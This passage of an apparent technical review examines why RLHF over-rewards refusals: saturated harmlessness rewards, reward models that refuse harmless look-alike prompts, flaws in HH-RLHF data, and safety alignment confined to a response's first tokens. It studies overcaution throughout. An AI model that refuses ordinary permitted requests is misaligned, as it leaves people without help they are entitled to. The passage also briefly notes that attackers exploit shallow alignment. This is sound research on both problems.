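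The experiments used general instructions and no separate harmlessness reward, but the theorem applies to any reward. It implies that saturation depends on the model as well as the reward. Harmlessness scores vary widely across the responses of a model that complies half the time, but are almost identical if SFT has already taught the model to refuse.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts, rewarding it for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe final answer. The safety reward was one minus a moderation system's highest harm score, so almost any plain refusal scored near the maximum. The safety of the answers levelled off much earlier than the harmfulness of the reasoning, which then dominated training. Because the competing goal was unusual, this result is weak evidence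 of how fast helpfulness improves. The researchers also trained the model on harmless prompts, with a reward for helpfulness, to keep it from collapsing into refusals.

### When the scores are almost equal

Reward models usually give finely graded scores, so exact ties are rare. Suppose four of the eight refusals score 0.901 and the other four 0.899, perhaps because the first four include an apology. The standard deviation is 0.001, so GRPO gives the first four an advantage of about 1 and the others about −1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a strong push towards apologising. When scores are near the maximum, training may therefore stall or reinforce incidental features. The therapy advice looks more like a result of reinforcing incidental features.

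*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) traces a related problem to the reward scale. A Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit. Suppose a rater would prefer one reply to a good reference reply 99% of the time, and a second reply 99.9% of the time. A person would see little difference between the two replies, but their scores differ by 2.3 points. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the probability of the second reply relative to the first by about ten.

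Wang and colleagues replace the raw score r with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref is the score of a reference reply that counts as good enough. Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with the raw score. Above it, u soon flattens out. In the same example, the second reply becomes only 1.01 times as likely relative to the first. The transformation deliberately gives the reward a ceiling, so that training concentrates on poor replies.

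They needed a standard for what counted as good enough on each goal. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they found that no canned reply would do, so they sampled 64 replies to each prompt from the starting model and set the standard at the estimated 85th percentile of those replies' scores. Their method therefore assumes the asymmetry that Bai and colleagues described.

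Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on a small PaLM 2 model, using reward models trained on the first batch of HH-RLHF. For each goal, models trained on the transformed reward beat the starting model more often than models trained on the raw reward, at every KL divergence they compared. The harmlessness models trained on the raw reward began to give similar replies to different questions, and often told users to see a doctor, a psychologist or a lawyer. The transformation, which limits the reward for very high scores, made this much less common. So the same odd advice appeared in a different model trained on the same kind of data.

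The transformation also changes how the helpfulness and harmlessness scores combine. Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second reply's high harmlessness score makes up for its poor helpfulness score. Adding the transformed scores amounts to multiplying the chances, which gives 0.81 for the first reply and 0.45 for the second. With β = 1, training favours the first reply by a factor of 1.8. This assumes that raters judge the two qualities independently for a given prompt and reply.

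The references also control which reward saturates first. A lower reference for harmlessness makes that reward saturate sooner, and training then shifts to helpfulness. When Wang and colleagues trained a model for both goals, they set the harmlessness reference at the median of the starting model's scores and the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile. Like adding helpfulness prompts, this shifts training away from harmlessness, but it doesn't teach the model how to write a better refusal.

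### A limit of the task or of the reward

A reward has a ceiling when a simple response already earns about the highest score it can give. Sometimes this happens because no better response exists. For example, if the task is to calculate 17 × 24 and the reward checks only the number, no answer is better than 408. But when a refusal earns the top score, the reward may simply fail to distinguish it from any better replies.

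Whether a better refusal exists depends partly on what harmlessness means. If it means only that the model gives no harmful help, a bare refusal may already be perfectly harmless, and an explanation or a safe alternative adds helpfulness. If it also covers what the user does next, a reply that talks someone out of a break-in is less harmful than a refusal that leads them to try another website. Bai and colleagues' hostage negotiator would then be both more helpful and less harmful than a bare refusal.

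The usual remedies for saturated rewards do not solve this problem. *DAPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that drops prompts whose replies all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until every prompt in a batch has mixed results. This saves computing time, but the model learns nothing from the saturated prompts. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares ways of learning from such prompts in reasoning tasks, and finds that adding plausible wrong answers to the group works best. The equivalent for harmful requests would be to add a harmful reply to a group of refusals. The scores would then differ, but all the refusals would still score alike, so the model would only relearn that refusing is better than complying.

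### Rewarding a better refusal

To teach a model better refusals, the reward has to tell them apart. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its safety training to do this. Its earlier method rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The new reward for a safety-related prompt is

r = h × s,

where s measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy and h how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A reply can earn h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives.

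Suppose a bare refusal to the email request gets s = 1 and h = 0.1, a refusal that explains how to report a hacked account gets s = 1 and h = 0.6, and working instructions for the break-in get s = 0 and h = 1. Multiplying h by s gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so a completely unsafe reply gets zero however helpful it is. Eight refusals of different quality now have different scores, so training can favour the better ones. Adding h and s instead would give the working instructions a reward of 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

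Yuan and colleagues compared two models built like OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining and other fine-tuning, and the same amount of safety training. One learned to refuse or comply, and the other had the new training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A language model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose). It also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

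On malicious prompts, the new training raised helpfulness by more than one point, while safety stayed about the same. On dual-use prompts, safety improved and helpfulness rose slightly. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, helpfulness rose by about half a point at the same level of safety.

People then compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table also includes two released models: o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training.

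| Human rating | Matched model, refusal training | Matched model, new training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is good evidence that refusal training left room for better replies to malicious requests. Most of the improvement was in helpfulness, so a narrow harmlessness score might have missed it and made the model seem already near its limit. On dual-use prompts, by contrast, safety itself could still improve.

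The size of the helpfulness gain needs careful interpretation because the automatic scale gives hard refusals the lowest rating by definition. Replacing bare refusals with explanations was therefore bound to raise the average. The scale also gives higher ratings to the kind of safe alternative that the new training encouraged. Human reviewers provide a useful check, since they chose the more helpful reply without using that scale and also favoured the new training.

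The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula either. OpenAI also changed the SFT examples to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer, and a refusal with alternatives, so some of the gain may have come from imitation before reinforcement learning began. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the new training made the matched model slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. Because they compared finished models, their results don't show whether harmlessness would still level off earlier than helpfulness under the new reward.

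Comparing the released models is a weaker test. In the automatic ratings, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could explain part of the gap.

Other researchers have also begun to grade safe replies by quality. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains search agents with a reward that penalises unsafe output and scores safe output by how helpful it is within the policy. *PsychoSafe* (2026) pairs 8,019 prompts with refusals that acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest something constructive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse unchanged but adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, so that the refusal includes an explanation and alternatives. All three aim for replies that are better than a bare refusal, which a model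 can't learn to write from a reward that only checks whether it refused.

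## What reward models trained for each goal come to prefer

A reward model that gives plain refusals nearly the top harmlessness score may have learned to recognise harm, or only to favour refusing. Most reward models learn from helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, which makes it hard to tell what each kind of data taught them. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore trained separate reward models for each goal and gave them all the same tests.

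### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models. They started from six small language models, three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness part, and on both together, using three random seeds each time.

The harmlessness-only models agreed with the crowdworkers on an average of 71.8% of held-out comparisons of the kind they had trained on, and the helpfulness-only models on 71.2%, so harmlessness choices were about as easy to predict as helpfulness choices. The models trained on both parts of the data averaged 67.3%.

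The large differences appeared on outside tests, many of them from *RewardBench* (2024). Each item in this benchmark has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model passes if it gives the better response the higher score, so guessing earns 50%. The better response is a refusal for harmful prompts and an answer for the harmless look-alikes from XSTest. The RM-Bench benchmark has a similar pair of tests and also takes its prompts from XSTest, so its results are not independent confirmation.

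| Test (better response) | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (refusal) | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests (refusal) | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts (refusal) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, look-alikes (answer) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| RM-Bench, harmful prompts (refusal) | 97.4% | 8.3% | 84.0% |
| RM-Bench, look-alikes (answer) | 11.6% | 91.7% | 57.8% |

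The harmlessness-only models nearly always prefer refusals, even when answering is right. In the XSTest rows, they scored the refusal higher for 98.7% of the harmful prompts and 94.2% of the harmless ones, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. A model that judged harm well would have a gap close to 100 points, and one that always favoured refusals would have none. The helpfulness-only models have a gap of 3 points, because they nearly always favour the answer. The models trained on both parts have a gap of 50 points.

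This happens because the harmlessness data come from red-teaming and include few prompts where refusing would be a mistake. A reward model can fit those comparisons about as well by preferring refusals as by judging harm, and preferring refusals is simpler. Only models also trained on many prompts where refusing is a mistake would fit their data much better by judging harm.

The harmlessness-only models seem to have learned a general preference for less forthcoming responses, with refusals as the extreme case. Their failures on the look-alikes could also come from judging harm by vocabulary, since those prompts use alarming words. But these models also did badly on ordinary requests. In the easiest AlpacaEval test, which compares better responses from GPT-4 Turbo with worse ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, they scored the GPT-4 Turbo response higher only 17.8% of the time. Alarming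 words in the prompt can't explain that result, since both responses answer the same prompt.

### A surprising result on instruction following

The harmlessness-only models did beat the helpfulness-only models on one kind of helpfulness test. The test comes from LLMBar, a set of response pairs introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Only one response in each pair follows the instruction. The "natural" pairs come from existing preference data, while the "adversarial" pairs are meant to fool a judge, usually by making the wrong response more polished.

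| LLMBar pairs | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | GPT-4 with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 44.4% | 61.4% | 93.5% |
| Adversarial (average of four sets) | 67.0% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as features learned for one goal helping with the other. They think the adversarial tests penalise superficial helpfulness, which the helpfulness-only models had learned to reward.

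The harmlessness-only models may have done well simply by favouring less polished responses. Their highest score, 74.3%, was on the largest adversarial set. For that set, Zeng and colleagues took the correct response from a weak model and the wrong one from a stronger model or a person answering a similar but different instruction. They also discarded pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. A judge that favoured the less polished response would do well on the remaining pairs.

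The reward models scored below chance on the natural pairs. If they had learned to check whether a response follows the instruction, they should have done well on these pairs too, as GPT-4 did. The same preference for less forthcoming responses could explain both their high adversarial scores and their low AlpacaEval scores.

### What the combined models keep

Tanwar and Atanasova use a score they call retention to measure how much a model trained on both goals keeps of what the single-goal models learned. Retention is the combined model's accuracy on the test items that at least one of the two single-goal models gets right. Correct guesses count too, so three models choosing at random between two responses would have a retention of about 0.5.

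Average retention was 0.62 on the harmlessness tests and 0.57 on the helpfulness tests. Among the harmlessness tests, it ranged from 0.87 for offensive requests to 0.33 for Do Not Answer, another set of requests that a model should refuse. Among the helpfulness tests, it ranged from 0.96 on a harder AlpacaEval test to 0.24 on the largest adversarial LLMBar set.

These averages don't show that combined training hurts helpfulness more than harmlessness. On the four adversarial LLMBar sets, most of the success that the combined models failed to retain came from the harmlessness-only models, which had probably relied on a shortcut. Without those sets, average retention on the helpfulness tests rises to 0.65, slightly above the harmlessness average.

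Accuracy gives a clearer picture, and it fell more for harmlessness than for helpfulness. On the easiest AlpacaEval test, the combined models did as well as the helpfulness-only models (88% and 87%). On dangerous requests, they scored the refusal higher only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the harmlessness-only models. They did much better on offensive requests. This may be because dangerous instructions, unlike insults, can look like a helpful response, with clear steps and plenty of detail.

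The proportions of the data may also matter, since there is much more helpfulness data than harmlessness data. Even so, a preference for refusals can be easy to learn from harmlessness data and still be outweighed when helpfulness data favor the opposite.

### Neurons that both goals use

To find where this conflict arises inside the models, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons, the units in a network's layers whose activations change with the input. They selected the most important neurons in each reward model by the size of their activations, then ablated them by setting those activations to zero.

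Ablating the selected neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness-only models, ablation lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support the goal the model was trained for and suppress the other.

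The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Ablation also moved the scores of preferred and rejected responses closer to zero, which weakened the models' preferences. Weaker preferences bring every result closer to chance, lowering high accuracies and raising low ones. On *RewardBench*, nearly all the single-goal models' results moved towards 50%. The harmlessness-only models, for example, went from 98.7% to 71.2% on harmful XSTest prompts and from 5.8% to 32.8% on look-alikes. They still favoured refusals almost equally for both kinds of prompt, with a gap of about 4 points before and after ablation. The rise on look-alikes therefore doesn't mean that ablation uncovered a suppressed ability to judge harm.

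In the combined models, however, the gap fell from 50 points to 13, so the ablated neurons seem to have helped these models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Of the neurons selected in at least one of the two single-goal models, 50% were selected in both. The overlap was 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated each group separately in the combined models.

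| Neurons ablated in the combined models | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both goals | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared group's larger size accounts for some of its effect. If the two original sets were the same size, a 50% overlap would make the shared group twice as large as either of the others. But its effect on harmlessness tests was more than eight times as large.

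A neuron can serve both goals without causing conflict, for example if it helps recognise the topic of a prompt. To test for conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations for the shared neurons from each single-goal model into the combined model. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. On helpfulness tests, the averages were closer to zero, at −0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones.

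There is therefore good evidence that these neurons carry conflicting signals about refusing and answering, but much weaker evidence that they carry a wider conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Small models and larger ones

Even within this small range, size mattered for the models trained on both parts. The gap on XSTest was 36 points for the smallest SmolLM2 model and 66 points for the largest. On held-out comparisons, the largest combined model came within about a point of its single-goal counterparts. But greater size did not make up for one-sided data, since the largest harmlessness-only model was right on only 4.4% of the look-alikes.

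Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern over a much wider range of model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from none to all, keeping the total at 42,000. Reward models trained only on one goal did far worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less affected by uneven mixtures. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at identifying the kind of request and then scoring the response accordingly.

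Reward models that other developers had already released show the same pattern. In *RewardBench*, the 8-billion-parameter model ArmoRM scored the refusal higher for every harmful XSTest prompt and the answer higher for 87% of the harmless look-alikes. For Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, tested through its implicit DPO reward, the corresponding figures were 81% and 42%, although it is larger. Two versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. Removing refusals from that data lowered the safety score from 74.3% to 61.0% and raised the chat score from 91.6% to 95.3%.

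The 54 small models are therefore a good guide to what one-sided comparisons teach, but a poor guide to how much conflict a large reward model would have. Tanwar and Atanasova also didn't train any chat models on the small models' scores, so their results can't show how a chat model would behave after that training.

### What the harmlessness comparisons contain

A preference for unforthcoming responses could come directly from HH-RLHF. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmlessness part and sorted these 4,200 into three groups.

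| Label | What the preferred response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to perform: nonsense, repetition, or not understanding the request | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer or opinion, though the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

Fewer than one in eight of the preferred responses were refusals a developer would want, and nearly four times as many were harmless only because the model had failed. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score confused responses above harmful ones, which is reasonable, but the data contain few examples of anything better than a confused response. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, though the differences are large.

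Some prompts were harmless. For example, one worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Training gives every comparison the same weight, so one about this prompt counts as much as one about a violent crime.

To see how this affects chat models, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with SFT and then DPO, on either the helpfulness part of the dataset or all of it. They tested the models on XSTest and counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

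| Model | Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness part | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness part | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The full dataset taught the models to refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, but some apparent refusals were failures to understand the question. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset used "sorry" in 20% of its responses, and Chehbouni and colleagues saw more responses apologising for not understanding. Counting refusals by their phrasing would include many of these apologies and so treat failures as safe behaviour.

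The models also learned to associate some groups with harm. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part. When Chehbouni and colleagues inserted different groups into the same harmless questions, the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Removing all comparisons whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms lowered its refusal rate on XSTest look-alikes from 33.7% to 23.2%, but also lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 61.2% to 49.2%. The same removal slightly raised the Pythia model's refusal rate on look-alikes.

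Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers too readily treat such failures as a necessary trade-off for safety. Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict when a user asks for help with a murder, but not when a harmless question happens to mention an ethnic group.

### Labelling each goal separately

HH-RLHF has one label per comparison, so a choice between two harmful responses looks the same as a choice between a harmful response and a safe one. For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), workers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the two responses independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the same research group, also keeps the two rankings separate.

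If a user asks how to become a serial killer, the workers choose a detailed plan as the more helpful response and a refusal as the more harmless one. They record both choices, so they don't have to decide which goal matters more.

Dai and colleagues train an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness labels. The cost model gives more harmful responses higher scores. If A is the more harmful response to a prompt and B the less harmful one, the loss is

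−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s(A) × C(A)) − log σ(s(B) × C(B)),

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe responses below it.

Suppose both responses are unsafe. Costs of 3 and 1 have the same difference as costs of 1 and −1, so a loss based only on comparisons is the same for both pairs. With the extra terms, the loss is 0.49 for the first pair and 1.75 for the second, because the cost of −1 wrongly classifies an unsafe response as safe. The extra terms therefore make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

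In the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds of data collection, both responses were unsafe in 44% of pairs, both were safe in 41%, and only 15% of pairs contained one of each. The safety labels give the cost model many examples of safe answers to ordinary prompts, which the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF largely lacks. That should make it harder for the model to learn that answering is always worse than refusing, but the design does not guarantee this, because a worker can still rank a refusal as more harmless than a safe answer.

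Training then aims for the highest average helpfulness reward at which

average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a constant that sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the model maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d),

and λ changes during training. It rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model is within it. An extremely safe refusal then earns little more than a safe answer, and training can turn to helpfulness. Like Wang and colleagues' transformed reward, this puts a deliberate ceiling on harmlessness, but workers' safety labels help decide where it lies.

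However, the limit applies to the average cost, so very safe refusals can offset a seriously harmful answer. With d at zero, for example, nine responses with a cost of −2 would make up for one with a cost of 10.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B over three rounds, and people judged the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the original. It also did better than models trained with a fixed balance between the two goals.

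A simpler remedy is to penalise refusals directly when the prompt is harmless. In their over-refusal experiment, Kim and Kumar averaged a helpfulness reward model's score with a rating from GPT-5-mini. The rating measured how strongly a response refused, on a five-point scale from a direct answer to a complete shutdown of the conversation. The reward then depends less on whether the helpfulness model has learned to score refusals low, but someone must first decide which prompts are harmless.

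## Why training changes the first words most

A refusal is usually recognisable from its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. If a reward model mainly favours refusals, a chat model may need to change little more than its opening words to score highly.

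Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety training shallow if it changes a model's output probabilities mainly in the first few tokens of a response. Their measurements cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether helpfulness training changes later tokens more than safety training does.

### Measuring the change token by token

Write c for the context at some point in a response, meaning the prompt and all the tokens so far. The change that training has made at that point is

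D(c) = KL(p(· | c) ‖ p₀(· | c)),

where p is the chat model and p₀, in this experiment, is the pretrained model.

Qi, Panda and colleagues paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused, and calculated D at every position in those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, each chat model predicted the next word much as its pretrained version did.

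A change at the start is enough to make a harmful answer very unlikely. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to almost zero, the probability of the whole answer falls almost to zero, even if the later probabilities stay the same. Those unchanged probabilities matter only if a response has already started badly. Attackers can exploit this weakness, so much of the research on shallow alignment comes from computer security.

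As Qi, Panda and colleagues point out, KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, so a high value could mean that the model became safer or less safe. They also compared finished chat models with pretrained ones, so their measurement combines the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning for both helpfulness and safety.

### Pretrained models can already finish a refusal

In another experiment, Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the pretrained models write the rest. GPT-4 rated the responses for harm on a five-point scale, and the table shows how often it gave the worst rating.

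| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting responses with "I cannot" prevented most of the harmful answers from models with no safety training. The models had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just declined to do. Safety training therefore only has to teach models to begin with a refusal, which helps explain why a thousand examples of refusals are so effective.

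Ordinary training also does little to change what the model writes after its first words. Nobody naturally writes an SFT example that gives two steps of a burglary plan and then declines to continue. In RLHF, once nearly all the model's responses to harmful requests open with a refusal, the reward can rarely penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

### Why the later words of a refusal teach little

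Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this observation into a theorem about gradients. By autoregressive consistency they mean a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. They assume that for each response in the safety data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for any small number ε, there is a position after which the starting model satisfies

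p₀(next token in the response | c) > 1 − ε.

In other words, after enough tokens the starting model is almost certain of each word that comes next.

When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, make almost no difference. Lyu and colleagues show that past the chosen position,

size of the gradient of p₀(· | c) < C × √(2ε),

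where the gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights and C limits how strongly the logits depend on those weights. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 × C. With ε = 0.0001, it is 0.014 × C. They then extend the argument to many steps of SFT or DPO. Each step leaves the later positions nearly as certain as before, so the next step hardly changes them either. This works only if the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps.

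The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two pretrained Llama models assigned to each token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few tokens, as they expected, but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this support for a "soft" version of the assumption, because a sentence can usually continue in many ways and 0.5 is already high for one exact token.

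At 0.5, however, the theorem adds no information. It limits the gradient to 1 × C, but algebra shows that the gradient can never exceed 0.5 × C, whatever the probabilities. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when the model assigns more than 87.5% probability to a single next token.

In SFT, each example pushes up the logit of its target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 5%, it gets a push of 0.95. A later token gets 0.01 if its probability is 99%, or 0.5 if it is 50%. In a 300-token refusal, the later pushes would add up to about 3 if every later token were at 99%, and about 150 if every one were at 50%. Even the smaller total is more than the first token's push, so training wouldn't be concentrated on the opening if all those pushes worked in the same direction.

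The later words of a refusal probably don't have to be nearly certain for training to be shallow. Suppose half the refusals in the data continue "I cannot" with "help" and half with "assist", and the starting model also gives each word 50%. One example pushes "help" up and the next pushes it down, so on average nothing changes. Training depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. If the starting model already continues refusals roughly as the training data do, training will be shallow even where each word is uncertain. This assumption is weaker and more plausible than near-certainty, but Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not cover it.

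*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) explains the pattern through the reward instead. Young defines the harm information of a position as its influence on whether the response turns out harmful, and proves that the KL divergence at each position follows harm information once training has settled. If a response is certain to be safe after "I cannot", no later word can improve its safety score, so the gradient vanishes at the later positions. In this explanation, it doesn't matter how predictable the later words are. The result also suggests that how far into a response training has an effect depends on the task. A mathematical solution can go wrong at any step, so a reward for correct answers should affect the whole solution.

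A third explanation would apply to every kind of training. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that early positions receive stronger gradients because early tokens influence all later predictions, while the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. This is hard to reconcile with pretraining, which uses the same token-by-token loss on long texts and teaches models to predict late tokens well.

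Their measurements also show that a response can change most per token at the beginning and still have most of its total change later. On harmful requests, the divergence between a Llama chat model and its pretrained version fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. In a 300-token response, the first five tokens at 1.8 would add up to 9, while the remaining 295 at 0.5 would add up to almost 148.

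### What refusing costs in KL divergence

The KL penalty in RLHF applies to whole responses, and a made-up example shows how cheaply a model can learn to refuse under it.

Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request 5% of the time. The cheapest way to make it always refuse is to remove every other response and scale up the refusals, keeping their relative probabilities:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) / 0.05 for every refusal y.

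Each refusal is now 20 times as likely as before, so the divergence is

ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats.

The 3-nat total doesn't depend on the length of the refusals. If the first token decides whether the response is a refusal, all 3 nats fall on that token, and the two models assign the same probabilities to every token after it. If training also narrows the model to one wording, the total is higher.

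Now suppose training for helpfulness changes the writing throughout an answer, by only 0.05 nats per token. Over 300 tokens that adds up to 15 nats, five times the KL divergence from the refusal. On a graph of scores against KL divergence, harmlessness could reach its maximum at 3 nats while helpfulness was still rising at 15. The curves would differ like this even if both goals needed the same number of training examples.

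The comparison depends on how rare the improved responses were at the start, though. If the starting model already writes an excellent answer about wine stains 5% of the time, it can learn to do so every time with the same divergence of 3 nats, spread thinly over the whole answer. Always producing a response that the starting model would give roughly once in 3.3 million attempts takes 15 nats. Refusal can also require a large divergence, almost 14 nats if a model that refuses one time in a million learns to always refuse. A plot against KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret without the starting model's refusal rate.

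The KL penalty also can't explain why the later part of a harmful answer stays unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues write that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens, but they measured this on harmful answers that the chat models almost never write. The penalty is averaged over what the model does write, so changing the later tokens of those answers would barely increase it. Changing them would also barely increase the reward, which is more likely why training leaves them unchanged.

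### The same pattern in ordinary answers

Chat models also differ most from pretrained ones at the start of ordinary answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models answer 1,000 mixed requests and checked how the corresponding pretrained models ranked each token. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the pretrained model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The models diverged less as the answers went on, and after about the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked, on average, in the pretrained model's top five.

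The words that changed most were related to style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Some come late in a response, such as "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. *Nudging* (2024) describes a similar comparison, in which chat and pretrained models disagreed more often where the pretrained model was less certain. This fits the idea that autoregressive consistency also applies outside safety. It also suggests that the start of a response is special mainly because so many beginnings are possible.

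These comparisons again include SFT. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by a different Qi, isolated the effect of preference fine-tuning by comparing a model before and after DPO on 1,000 ordinary instructions. As in the safety experiments, the divergence was high at the first tokens and much lower later on.

They also tested which part of a response holds the information in preference data. They cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length, trained small reward models on the shortened responses, and tested the models on *RewardBench*. The table compares training on whole responses with training on the first quarter of each.

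| Preference data | Chat accuracy, whole → first quarter | Safety accuracy, whole → first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 80.7% → 59.8% | 82.2% → 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 79.5% → 76.4% | 74.2% → 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 95.5% → 82.9% | 67.3% → 60.8% |
| SHP (written by people) | 82.0% → 77.1% | 79.1% → 75.9% |

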